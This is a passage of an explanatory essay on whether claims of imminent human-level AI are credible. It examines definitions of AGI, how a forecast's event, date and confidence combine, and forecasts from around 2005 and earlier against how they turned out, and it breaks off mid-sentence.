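# Can anyone credibly claim that human-level AI is imminent?

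## What does it mean to say that human-level AI is imminent?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do most of the mental work people do at least as well as they can. It is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues on how to define AGI, traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology. People were already discussing the goal at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the modern field of AI began, and from time to time since then people have announced that it was near.

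Some of those who said human-level AI was coming soon now say it has arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it proclaimed an "AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

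It matters who claims that human-level AI is imminent, and on what grounds, because such claims can have significant consequences. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Investors pay attention too. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, reports a count by the investment firm The Motley Fool: 29 companies used AGI language in filings with the US securities regulator between January 2023 and mid-October 2026, and 21 of them began after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. Companies are more guarded than their executives. Of 515 large listed firms, only Meta has used such language in an annual report. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the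 working definition of AGI also determines when someone can declare that it has arrived, and that the timing can move valuations and trigger or defer regulation. A company that profits from such a declaration may still be right, but its definition is a poor public standard until someone independent has checked it.

A claim of imminence has three parts: an event, a date by which it will happen, and the speaker's confidence that it will. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" (quoted by Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*). He did not define AGI, give a date, or say how confident he was. OpenAI's charter is more specific. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project under certain conditions, typically "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Together with the charter's definition of success,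 this condition contains all three parts, though the charter does not name anyone to judge when it is met.

### The event

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, gave the plainest definition in 2005. He argued that if human-level AI were real, "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated", and he called this the employment test. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so his test includes physical work that most later definitions leave out.

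Read strictly, the test gives only a necessary condition. Human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks, but the converse does not follow, since a few thousand special-purpose devices might do those tasks between them, with none able to do another's job. Nilsson recognised this and asked for general-purpose systems that could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted his test as a pragmatic goal because they thought human intelligence too varied for any fine-grained measure.

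OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a stricter definition than Nilsson's, because the systems must do the work better than people and with little supervision, not just be able to do it. The charter doesn't specify whether the work includes physical jobs such as roofing. Morris and colleagues guess that it does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They also worry that a test of economic value encourages people to wait for deployment, which law or custom might delay for years after a machine is capable of the job. OpenAI gives another definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. By April 2026 the company had published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, according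 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Morris and colleagues define levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on breadth (how many kinds of non-physical task it can do, including learning new skills) and depth (how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill). A general system that is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person is "Emerging AGI". As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the higher thresholds, "Competent" requires the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and the next level the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The levels show how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues think that many older conceptions of AGI fit the Competent level, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter better matches the 99th-percentile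 level, which is two levels higher.

The ladder lacks a standard set of tasks for placing a system on it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply something similar from psychology in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental skills and its command of them. They divide those skills into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and vision. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

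OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. That year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued that it and its rivals were already AGI because they could discuss and do such a wide range of things. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots available that September, including ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple code but unreliable at mathematics and matters of fact. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%, with zeros for reasoning, vision, hearing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 also could not clean a house or help a roofer. These people could all agree about what GPT-4 did and still reach different verdicts.

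The later model GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but still zero for storing memories. Since the ten abilities count equally, a machine that was perfect at everything else but could not retain what it had learned last week would score 90% and fall short. It might pass OpenAI's charter test if most valuable work turned out not to need such memory, or if engineers found a way around the lack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

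Aguilera Briones similarly tested a common claim against several definitions of AGI: that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychological test batteries or efficiency in learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions because there was too little evidence that machines had replaced labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not hold for the stronger systems of late 2026. But the differences between definitions are hard to attribute to one scorer's preferences, and forecasts also vary with the definition used. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that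 outperform workers at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed over time. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for *Scientific American* in September 2026, writes that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. In the 1990s, he writes, the term was used by a few researchers who wanted to build thinking machines when that was an embarrassing thing to want. They cared about generality, and expected machines to pass the human level without stopping there. Since then, generality has been conflated with superhuman ability. The two are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions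 that show the change. One requires reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" that of humans, and another requires an AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A forecast that AI will meet one of these definitions should not be credited as a forecast that it will meet the other.

No existing test can settle whether an AI has reached human level. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the ladder paper, finds that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The benchmark that Brockman declared saturated on Astra's launch day covers exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.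 The benchmark's makers declined to call Astra AGI.

### Is the term too vague to use?

Hanna and Bender would say that comparing definitions gives the term too much credit. AGI, they write, "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". People define it to suit their own economic arrangements or their mystique, and the term then serves political ends. Promises of AGI helped to motivate the Stargate data-centre programme and a bill to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. If Hanna and Bender are right, "AGI is imminent" is worse than false, because it makes no claim that could turn out to be false.

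The objection seems to succeed against Son, Brockman and Huang, but it does not apply to someone who defines the term. Hanna and Bender's own essay contains the counterexample. They report that, in a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. That definition can be used to make a forecast and check it against financial records, but it has very little to do with intelligence. A precise definition is therefore easy to give, but it is harder to give one for something that deserves to be called AGI.

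More evidence may not bring agreement on what "intelligence" means. Aguilera Briones likens it to the concepts that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested, which both describe and appraise, so that competent users keep disagreeing even once the facts are known. That seems right about the word, but someone can still claim that AI will meet a specific definition by a specific date. Listeners can judge that claim on its own terms and then decide whether they care about it. If "AGI" without a definition is too vague to support the claim that AGI is near, it is also too vague to support the claim that it is decades away.

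### The date and the confidence

Speakers prefer to say "soon", which can mean two years or twenty, even though a date is easy to give. Unclear confidence causes more confusion, because it is easy to slide between saying that human-level AI within five years is possible, more likely than not, or certain. Each of these claims needs different evidence. "Imminent" ordinarily means that human-level AI is more likely than not within five years.

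Saying that human-level AI could arrive soon is useful if it means that the chance is too large to ignore, not just that no law of nature forbids it. To support that claim, a speaker needs one route that could work in the time and no known obstacle that would block it. In November 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, and added, "We also might not" (Zvi, in *AI #195*). That is honest, and compatible with a probability of 5% or of 60%. He specified the event, date and confidence more exactly in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, where he put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that others were treating what was only a possibility as a baseline.

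Showing that an event is more likely than not, rather than merely possible, requires combining probabilities. Suppose that whether human-level AI arrives soon depends on four conditions: progress continues at its current pace, benchmarks reflect real work, there is enough money and electricity, and no government or company imposes a long halt. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 80%, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the event is unlikely even though each condition is likely. Conversely, if there are two independent routes to the event, each with only a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. A good argument for one condition, or against one route, is therefore not enough to establish whether the event is more likely than not.

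To be certain that human-level AI is imminent, one would have to rule out every way the prediction could fail, including unforeseen ones. A real chance of a long pause is enough to make certainty unjustified, as is the chance of a technical obstacle nobody has met yet. Mowshowitz mentions both deliberate slowing and random variation, since small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates dramatically.

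People who think human-level AI is far off can also make weaker or stronger claims. A sceptic who denies that it is certain to arrive within five years is committed to almost nothing. One who denies that it is more likely than not must show that the chance is no better than even. One who denies that it is possible is claiming certainty that it will not happen, and has the same burden of proof as an enthusiast who is certain that it will.

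A forecaster's *prior* is the probability they give to an event before considering a particular piece of evidence. If one person gave human-level AI within five years a one-in-twenty chance before seeing Astra's results, and another gave it one in three, the same results could reasonably raise the second person's estimate above one half and leave the first person's well below it. Arguing about Astra will not settle their disagreement, because it comes from their different priors.

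*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Measuring it takes many forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single prediction. Even a rough record helps, because a listener who knows which way a source tends to err can allow for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and judged that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and that almost everyone else had expected progress to be too slow.

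A *resolution criterion* is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. AGI Society reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote one by listing ten tasks and agreeing to treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Because the tasks are already listed, people can dispute them before anyone knows the result.

### Credible and true

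A claim that something will happen by a certain date is credible if the reasons its maker gives at the time justify the confidence expressed, and true if the event happens by that date. Someone who predicted from a horoscope in 2005 that a machine would beat the best human Go players by 2017 would have made a true claim, but not a credible one. If a forecaster gives good reasons for a 60% chance and the event doesn't happen, that doesn't refute the forecast, because about four in ten such forecasts should fail.

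Being credible is also different from being well informed. An engineer inside a laboratory may have seen results that would convince anybody, but until she describes them, the public knows only that she is confident, not why. If human-level AI does arrive in 2027, Son's "very, very soon" will look prescient, but it will still have been poorly supported when he said it. We should likewise judge forecasts from 2005 by what their makers could have known then.

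## What could forecasters know in 2005?

In 2005, AI researchers could build machines that did one difficult thing well, but none that could do many different things. That October, five driverless vehicles finished the Grand Challenge, a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first race, a year and a half earlier, no vehicle had travelled eight miles. Other successes were just as narrow. In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of the field. *AI conference returns to college after 50 yrs* (2006), a report in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, said that computers could do calculus, play chess and do some translation, and that robots could vacuum floors. Peter Norvig told the conference that statistical methods could now translate between Arabic and English with reasonable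 accuracy, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. A listener might have taken this as a hint that large amounts of data could replace expert knowledge, but at the time the evidence was only about translation.

The researchers at AI@50 did not agree on how to get from these successes to human-level AI. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 meeting and coined the term "artificial intelligence", still favoured logic, while others thought probability had largely replaced it. Some wanted the field to go back to studying how people think, and others were happy with anything that worked. They had no general theory of intelligence or learning that could settle the argument.

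In 2005, neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems, were one option among many, and most researchers preferred others. A neural network has input units and output units joined by weighted connections, and it learns by adjusting the weights until it produces the right outputs. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who worked on neural networks, explained them in roughly those terms in The Open University's *Artificial intelligence* (2005), and suggested that one might someday keep a car at the right speed. Lecture slides that Nilsson used in April 2008 list 22 technical tools the field had developed. Neural networks are one of them, and his example is a 1987 program that learned to pronounce English text. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues did not publish a practical way to train networks with many layers until 2006.

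The same slides listed six ways people had tried to reach human-level AI, including programming logical reasoning, imitating the brain and simulating evolution. Nilsson asked which would succeed and answered, "We'll have to wait and see!" He also told his students that people were using the new tools in genomics, medicine and business, and that few were working towards human-level AI.

Forecasters had no measure with which to plot the field's progress towards human-level AI. Chess programs had ratings and driverless vehicles had miles, but nobody could convert one into the other, and no benchmark covered a broad range of mental work. Nilsson's employment test might have served if someone had run it every year, but nobody did. His slides include a chart, which he credits to Peter Hart, that seems to joke about this problem. It places a 40-year-old diagnostician at about 1970, a 20-year-old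 hot-rod driver at 2005 and a ten-year-old child at a date marked only with question marks, as if AI were progressing backwards through human ages. The abilities people acquire first were indeed proving the hardest to program, so success at expert work did not show how much was left to do.

### The price of computing

One relevant quantity, the cost of computing, did have a long and well-measured history. It had been falling for decades, a trend usually summed up as Moore's Law, which in its popular form says that computers double in power about every eighteen months. *A.I. Gone Awry* (Kassan 2006), an attack on the whole field in *Skeptic* magazine, accepted that a personal computer should by then be about 100,000 times as powerful as one from 25 years before. That figure follows from Moore's Law, since 25 years allow nearly 17 doublings, which multiply power by roughly 100,000.

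Anyone could run the same calculation forwards. The trend allowed 16 more doublings by 2029, an improvement of about 65,000 times, and nearly 27 by 2045, or about 100 million times. But it allowed only about three by 2010, a tenfold improvement. So even a forecaster who trusted the trend completely, and thought AI lacked only computing power, would have had to explain how a tenfold improvement could produce human-level AI when the machines of 2005 could cross a desert but not hold a telephone conversation.

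A forecaster needed two more numbers to get from the price of computing to a date for human-level AI. The first was how much computing the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had put it at about 100 trillion operations a second. Kassan's figures, which he gave to make a different point, imply far more. He says the cerebral cortex has a thousand trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), each needing at least ten thousand numbers to describe it, and thinks a computer might have to process all those numbers a thousand times a second. At one operation per number, that is 100 million times Moravec's estimate. If computing doubled every eighteen months, it would take forty years to grow by that much.

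The second number was how long the software would take once the hardware was good enough, and forecasters had no trend to estimate it from. Kassan pointed out that word processors had not become 100,000 times better along with the computers they ran on. If Moravec's estimate was right, the fastest supercomputer of 2008 had ten times the power of a brain, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

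Bostrom (1997) made this kind of argument responsibly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware, considered how people might create the software, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He was still adding postscripts in October 2005. Yet he put the overall probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and argued only that people should take the possibility seriously.

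### What the optimists could show

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had the most data. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, he forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it would hold a typed conversation well enough for a judge to take it for a person. He forecast the "singularity" for about 2045, when advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people go beyond biology and upload their brains. *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a sceptical but friendly response by a theoretical computer scientist, describes how Kurzweil found exponential trends almost everywhere he looked, including in transistor density, the resolution of brain scans, the cost of DNA sequencing and the number of internet hosts. Kurzweil knew that exponential growth always ends, but he expected these trends to last until they met physical limits.

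The trends were real, and they made Kurzweil's forecast much better than a guess, but they measured things that might help produce intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He proposed to get from one to the other by reverse-engineering the brain, which is why the resolution of brain scans mattered to him. The evidence on that approach in 2005 was discouraging. Biologists had studied the nematode worm *C. elegans* for about forty years and had mapped its entire nervous system of some three hundred neurons, but according to Kassan, nobody had managed to build a computer model of it. The worm has about seven thousand synapses, and the human cortex has over 100 billion times as many. Better scanners would supply a more detailed map of the brain, but even a complete map had not been enough to model the worm.

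At AI@50, Kurzweil said we could be confident of having a machine able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many attendees disagreed. He could have defended 2029 as a reasonable middle estimate, but his confidence was harder to defend because he would have had to know that the step from hardware to software would happen on schedule.

Ian Pearson, who led the futurology unit at British Telecom (BT), gave earlier dates with less justification. In February 2005 he said that computers as smart as people were possible "any time after 2015", according to the Sydney Morning Herald's *Inside the future* (2005). By May, Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) reported that he expected conscious computers with "superhuman levels of intelligence" by 2020, while BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* (2005) reported only that a conscious computer could be available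 by then. The three reports differ on what he predicted and how confident he was, so it is hard to know exactly what he was claiming. The reporters may have introduced some of these differences.

Pearson's grounds were clearer. AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005) reports his claim that Sony's new PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as its predecessor and had one per cent of the processing power of a human brain. He thought the PlayStation 5 would probably equal the brain. That would take a tenfold gain in each of the next two generations, which is modest beside the 35-fold gain Sony had just announced. It was a sensible forecast about consoles, and Sony did release the PlayStation 5 in 2020. But nothing in the argument concerns intelligence. Pearson said that his colleagues were "already looking at" how one might structure a conscious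 computer, which suggests that they did not yet know how.

BT also cited its record. In the press release for the August 2005 edition of its Technology Timeline, reposted as *BT's Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005), it claimed an accuracy rate of 80 to 90 per cent since the early 1990s and gave text messages, email spam and web search engines as examples. BT had scored itself, and the release does not explain how. Even if the figure is right, the examples are all communications products, which a telephone company could foresee because its own engineers and competitors were working on them. Predicting those correctly is weak evidence that BT could predict conscious machines. The Irish Times' *Send in the robots* noted that the timeline also listed digital X-ray glasses for 2008 and time travel for 2031. BT was willing to date a technology without knowing how it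 would work, so its dates for AI deserve little weight.

The boldest dates came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known voices warning about the dangers of AI. In Yudkowsky (1999), a mailing-list post headed *Re: Singularity?*, he gave 2020 as the date by which other researchers would succeed without him. He wanted to succeed by 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance if somebody gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He later recalled that he would once have said 2005 to 2020, a range he reached by widening his real guess of 2008 to 2015 until anything earlier or later seemed unlikely. Widening a guess is good practice, but he could not support the original guess, and the wider range still left almost no room for AI taking fifty years. Yudkowsky himself came to think poorly of this work, and told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the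 work of a different person.

Two other optimists were trying to build human-level AI. Jeff Hawkins had made his fortune with the PalmPilot, a handheld computer. On 24 March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that he was starting a company, Numenta, to do this by applying neuroscience. He planned to give a machine artificial senses and let it learn a model of the world, which it could use to draw analogies and make predictions. Kassan quotes his conclusion, "Yes, we can build intelligent machines", and remarks that Alan Turing had proposed something similar in 1948. Hawkins could show that he was a gifted engineer with a theory, but announcing a new company could not show that he was close to human-level AI. For that, he would have needed a machine that did something no other machine could do.

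Ben Goertzel was in much the same position with his company Novamente, which was trying to build a general intelligence when most of the field had given up on the idea. People who work directly on a problem may see how to solve it before anyone else does, so it would be wrong to dismiss them just because they were few. But an outsider in 2005 could not tell which builders had found a solution and which only believed they had. Several had incompatible designs, so most of them had to be wrong.

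Almost none of these forecasters claimed that human-level AI was imminent. In 2005, Kurzweil's date was 24 years away and Pearson's dates were ten to fifteen years away. Only the young Yudkowsky had put it within about five years, and he was expressing a hope that depended on funding he did not have.

### Doubters and agnostics

McCarthy gave the best short statement of how much anyone knew. Replying to Kurzweil in 2002, he wrote that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances: "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years", though he doubted that it would take as long as 500. His uncertainty follows from his view of the problem, because if progress depends on an idea that nobody has had, nobody can measure how much of the idea is still missing. McCarthy had reason to be careful. At AI@50 he said that he had hoped the 1956 meeting would make a substantial dent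 in the problem, "and it didn't" (The Independent, 2006).

He was still willing to give an opinion despite this ignorance. Asked at AI@50 about the next fifty years, he said human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Four others from the 1956 meeting were also there, and three of them gave their views on how far machines would get. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to have something like feelings by 2056 but not to reach human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. These men had followed the subject for as long as anyone alive. If evidence in 2006 had pointed clearly to a date, they were the people most likely to have noticed it, and their views would not have differed so much.

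Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told The Open University in September 2005 that researchers did not know what they were trying to model, which made the problem hard to estimate. When a person looks at a blank sheet of paper or finds something funny, a good deal is happening that nobody could describe well enough to program. He thought the field had "a huge way to go". Sharkey went further in the same series of interviews. Her hunch was that building a whole intelligent system was impossible in principle, because someone outside the machine would always be supplying its goals. Her argument would need a good deal of work before it could show this.

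Kassan claimed much more than Sloman. He called the pursuit of human-level AI futile and compared its goal to a mirage. Some of his evidence was good, including the worm and the history of Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, had once expected human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. Cyc's trouble was a reason to doubt that approach, but Kassan's case against every approach relied mainly on an argument about scale. If each synapse in the cortex needed the equivalent of one line of code, he reasoned, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and the chance of completing it would be "effectively zero".

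That argument was weak even by the standards of 2006. A neural network acquires its connection weights in training, so nobody writes them by hand. Kassan acknowledged that the program for a simulated brain might be simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he declared the distinction unimportant. It is crucial, because his figures for failed projects come from software that people had to write and debug line by line. He also calculated that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times as complicated as any artificial neural network yet built. That gap doesn't show that the goal is unreachable, because it is only about 39 doublings, and networks growing at the pace of Moore's Law would have closed it in roughly 60 years. He seems to have made a slip in giving 17 million as the largest number of connections in a small network, since the layout he describes has about 12,000. Correcting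 it makes the wait about 75 years.

He ended by comparing AI to aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight there were jets and airlines, whereas fifty years after the Dartmouth proposal AI had "nothing but promises and failures". This comparison is unfair because it counts aviation's fifty years from a working machine and AI's from a grant application. A fair comparison would start with the first serious attempts to build a flying machine, which began much more than fifty years before anyone succeeded.

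Aaronson was more careful, and his main reason for doubt resembles McCarthy's. In his field, theoretical computer science, people can often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it. Experience had taught him to look for an easier question that had to be answered first, and to be wary of estimating how long the original would take. He wrote that, in hindsight, even the greatest mathematicians could say almost nothing useful about how far they were from a proof. Yet when he imagined being forced at gunpoint to guess, he said that human-level AI looked like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia", with room for surprises. His own reasoning doesn't support that guess, because if the best researchers can't tell how far they are from a solution, they can't tell that it is a thousand years away.

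Yudkowsky, who had by then abandoned his early dates, made this objection in the comments below Aaronson's post. He agreed that Moore's Law was no guide to AI, but he thought Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was distant. A problem feels hard to anyone who does not know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, questioned the word "millennia". He could think of a few goals people had reached by steady work over centuries, but essentially none that had taken millennia.

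Some doubt also reflected what people wanted to be true. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in a 2008 interview that he would have been extremely upset if AI had come close to human intelligence in thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He was glad that there was still a long way to go. People often suspected Kurzweil of believing his 2045 forecast because he wanted to live forever, but Hofstadter's remarks show that someone could just as easily want human-level AI to be far off.

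### The polls

The nearest thing to a systematic survey in 2005 came from William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation. For the *NBIC3 report* (2005), he asked 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies" to date 76 possible achievements in nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The achievement with the latest median date, 2085, was that "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. The panel expected a complete map of the brain's connections by 2050, and by 2070 a science able to describe beliefs and desires as well-defined computations. These dates suggest that they thought human-level AI would follow from understanding the brain.

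AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, notes on its *Bainbridge Survey* page that few of the 26 panelists worked in the field. The ones it looked up included an official from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bainbridge wrote that nobody could expect the panel to predict accurately, and that he wanted only a convenient record of how far away they judged each goal to be. He reported medians because they are insensitive to extreme answers such as "never", but they also hide disagreement. A median of 2085 could come from 26 answers close to 2085, or from a panel split between 2030 and never.

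At AI@50, someone polled the participants on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". Of those who answered, 41% said more than fifty years, 41% said never, and 18% said sooner. The poll is weak evidence that the profession was pessimistic, because little is known about it. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), nobody knows how many people took part, and the original record is no longer available. The page also cites a warning from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of them were probably students. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) instead describes them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers. Muehlhauser may well be right, since DARPA and other sponsors had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. The question was also unusually demanding. A respondent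 who thought that a computer might do any job but would never be conscious could reasonably have answered "never".

Other polls of the time gave much earlier dates. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked people online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and most of the 888 who replied expected it within fifty years. In 2009 Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and a majority expected it fairly soon. Goertzel's team concluded that significant numbers of informed people in all three polls thought human-level AI was likely around the middle of the century. The AI@50 result doesn't fit that description, since 82% of its respondents had chosen a later date or never.

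The poll results depended largely on who was asked. People at a conference on general AI and people who answered a futurist's online question gave early dates, while a mixed audience at an academic anniversary gave late ones. A forecaster who had seen all of these polls in 2005 could have concluded that opinion was divided, but could not have known which group to believe, because none of them had a record of forecasting AI well.

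### Was any date defensible?

Suppose that a forecaster in 2005 took McCarthy's remark literally and allowed for any wait between one year and 500. If she spread her belief evenly over the years, she would give human-level AI a 1% chance by 2010 and about 5% by 2029, Kurzweil's date for the Turing test. If she instead treated equal ratios as equally likely, so that a wait of one to five years was as probable as one of five to 25, she would give it about 26% by 2010 and 51% by 2029. These numbers are only an illustration, and the second method is very generous to the first few years, given that nobody had a working design. But they show that human-level AI by Kurzweil's date could seem unlikely or about as likely as not, depending on how she interpreted the same remark. Neither method made it more likely than not within five years.

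To justify a probability above one half for human-level AI by 2010, a forecaster in 2005 would have needed evidence that was more likely if AI was five years away than if it was fifty years away. Everything she could point to, including driverless vehicles, cheap computers and enthusiastic founders, was just as likely in either case.

Yudkowsky's reply to Aaronson contains a good argument against being too sure that AI was distant in 2005. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a hundred years away, and looked exactly the same when they were five years away. If so, the lack of visible signs in 2005 was poor evidence, and forecasters should have taken a small chance of imminent AI seriously instead of giving it a probability of zero. But the same argument rules out claiming a large chance, because if the last five years before a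 breakthrough look like all the years before them, nobody can tell from the outside that they have begun.

The best case for the optimists of 2005 is that Kurzweil was right to measure computing power. Neural networks improved greatly when people trained them with far more computing power and data, and the field reorganised around that fact from about 2012. Much of the hardware came from graphics chips, which video games had made cheap, so even Pearson's interest in the PlayStation was more reasonable than it looked. Kassan missed the importance of computing power when he told his readers that Moore's Law would not help, as did the many researchers who expected progress to come mainly from better theory.

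Kurzweil deserves credit for that, but his dates were still not well supported in 2005, because he didn't know how the computing trend would lead to the result. He could not have known that neural networks would turn computing into general ability, when they were one of 22 entries on Nilsson's list. He expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, but the systems that succeeded learned mostly from text and images on the internet. He also could not have known how much companies would spend. If computing per dollar doubled every eighteen months, it would grow about a thousandfold between 2005 and 2020. The largest training runs grew by much more than that because companies were willing to pay for them.

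Even the people most committed to building general AI did not expect this. In 2009, Goertzel and colleagues asked their 21 specialists what difference $100 billion a year would make. Most thought it would not help much, and several thought it would slow the work down. Many believed progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. No technical approach had strong support from more than a few of the specialists, and probability theory had the most.

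Kurzweil's argument would have been much stronger if somebody had trained the same kind of system with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computing, and had shown that it improved steadily across many unrelated tasks. He could then have used the price of computing to forecast ability as well as hardware. In 2005 nobody had run that experiment, and few people would have thought it worth the money.

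## How have past predictions turned out?

Several founders of AI predicted human-level machines by dates that have now passed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion until IBM's Deep Blue did, forty years after the talk.

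The mathematician I. J. Good revised his prediction several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. In 1965 he thought a machine far cleverer than any person was more likely than not by the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved 16 years later in the eight years since 1962. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. It was still unsolved when he died in 2016.

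### How typical were the famous failures?

In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources. He concluded that forecasters were indeed too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated how optimistic they were. These writers often cite Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. But Simon may still have meant that machines would be able to do all of this work, since people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, provided the machines' lead is greater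 in other jobs.

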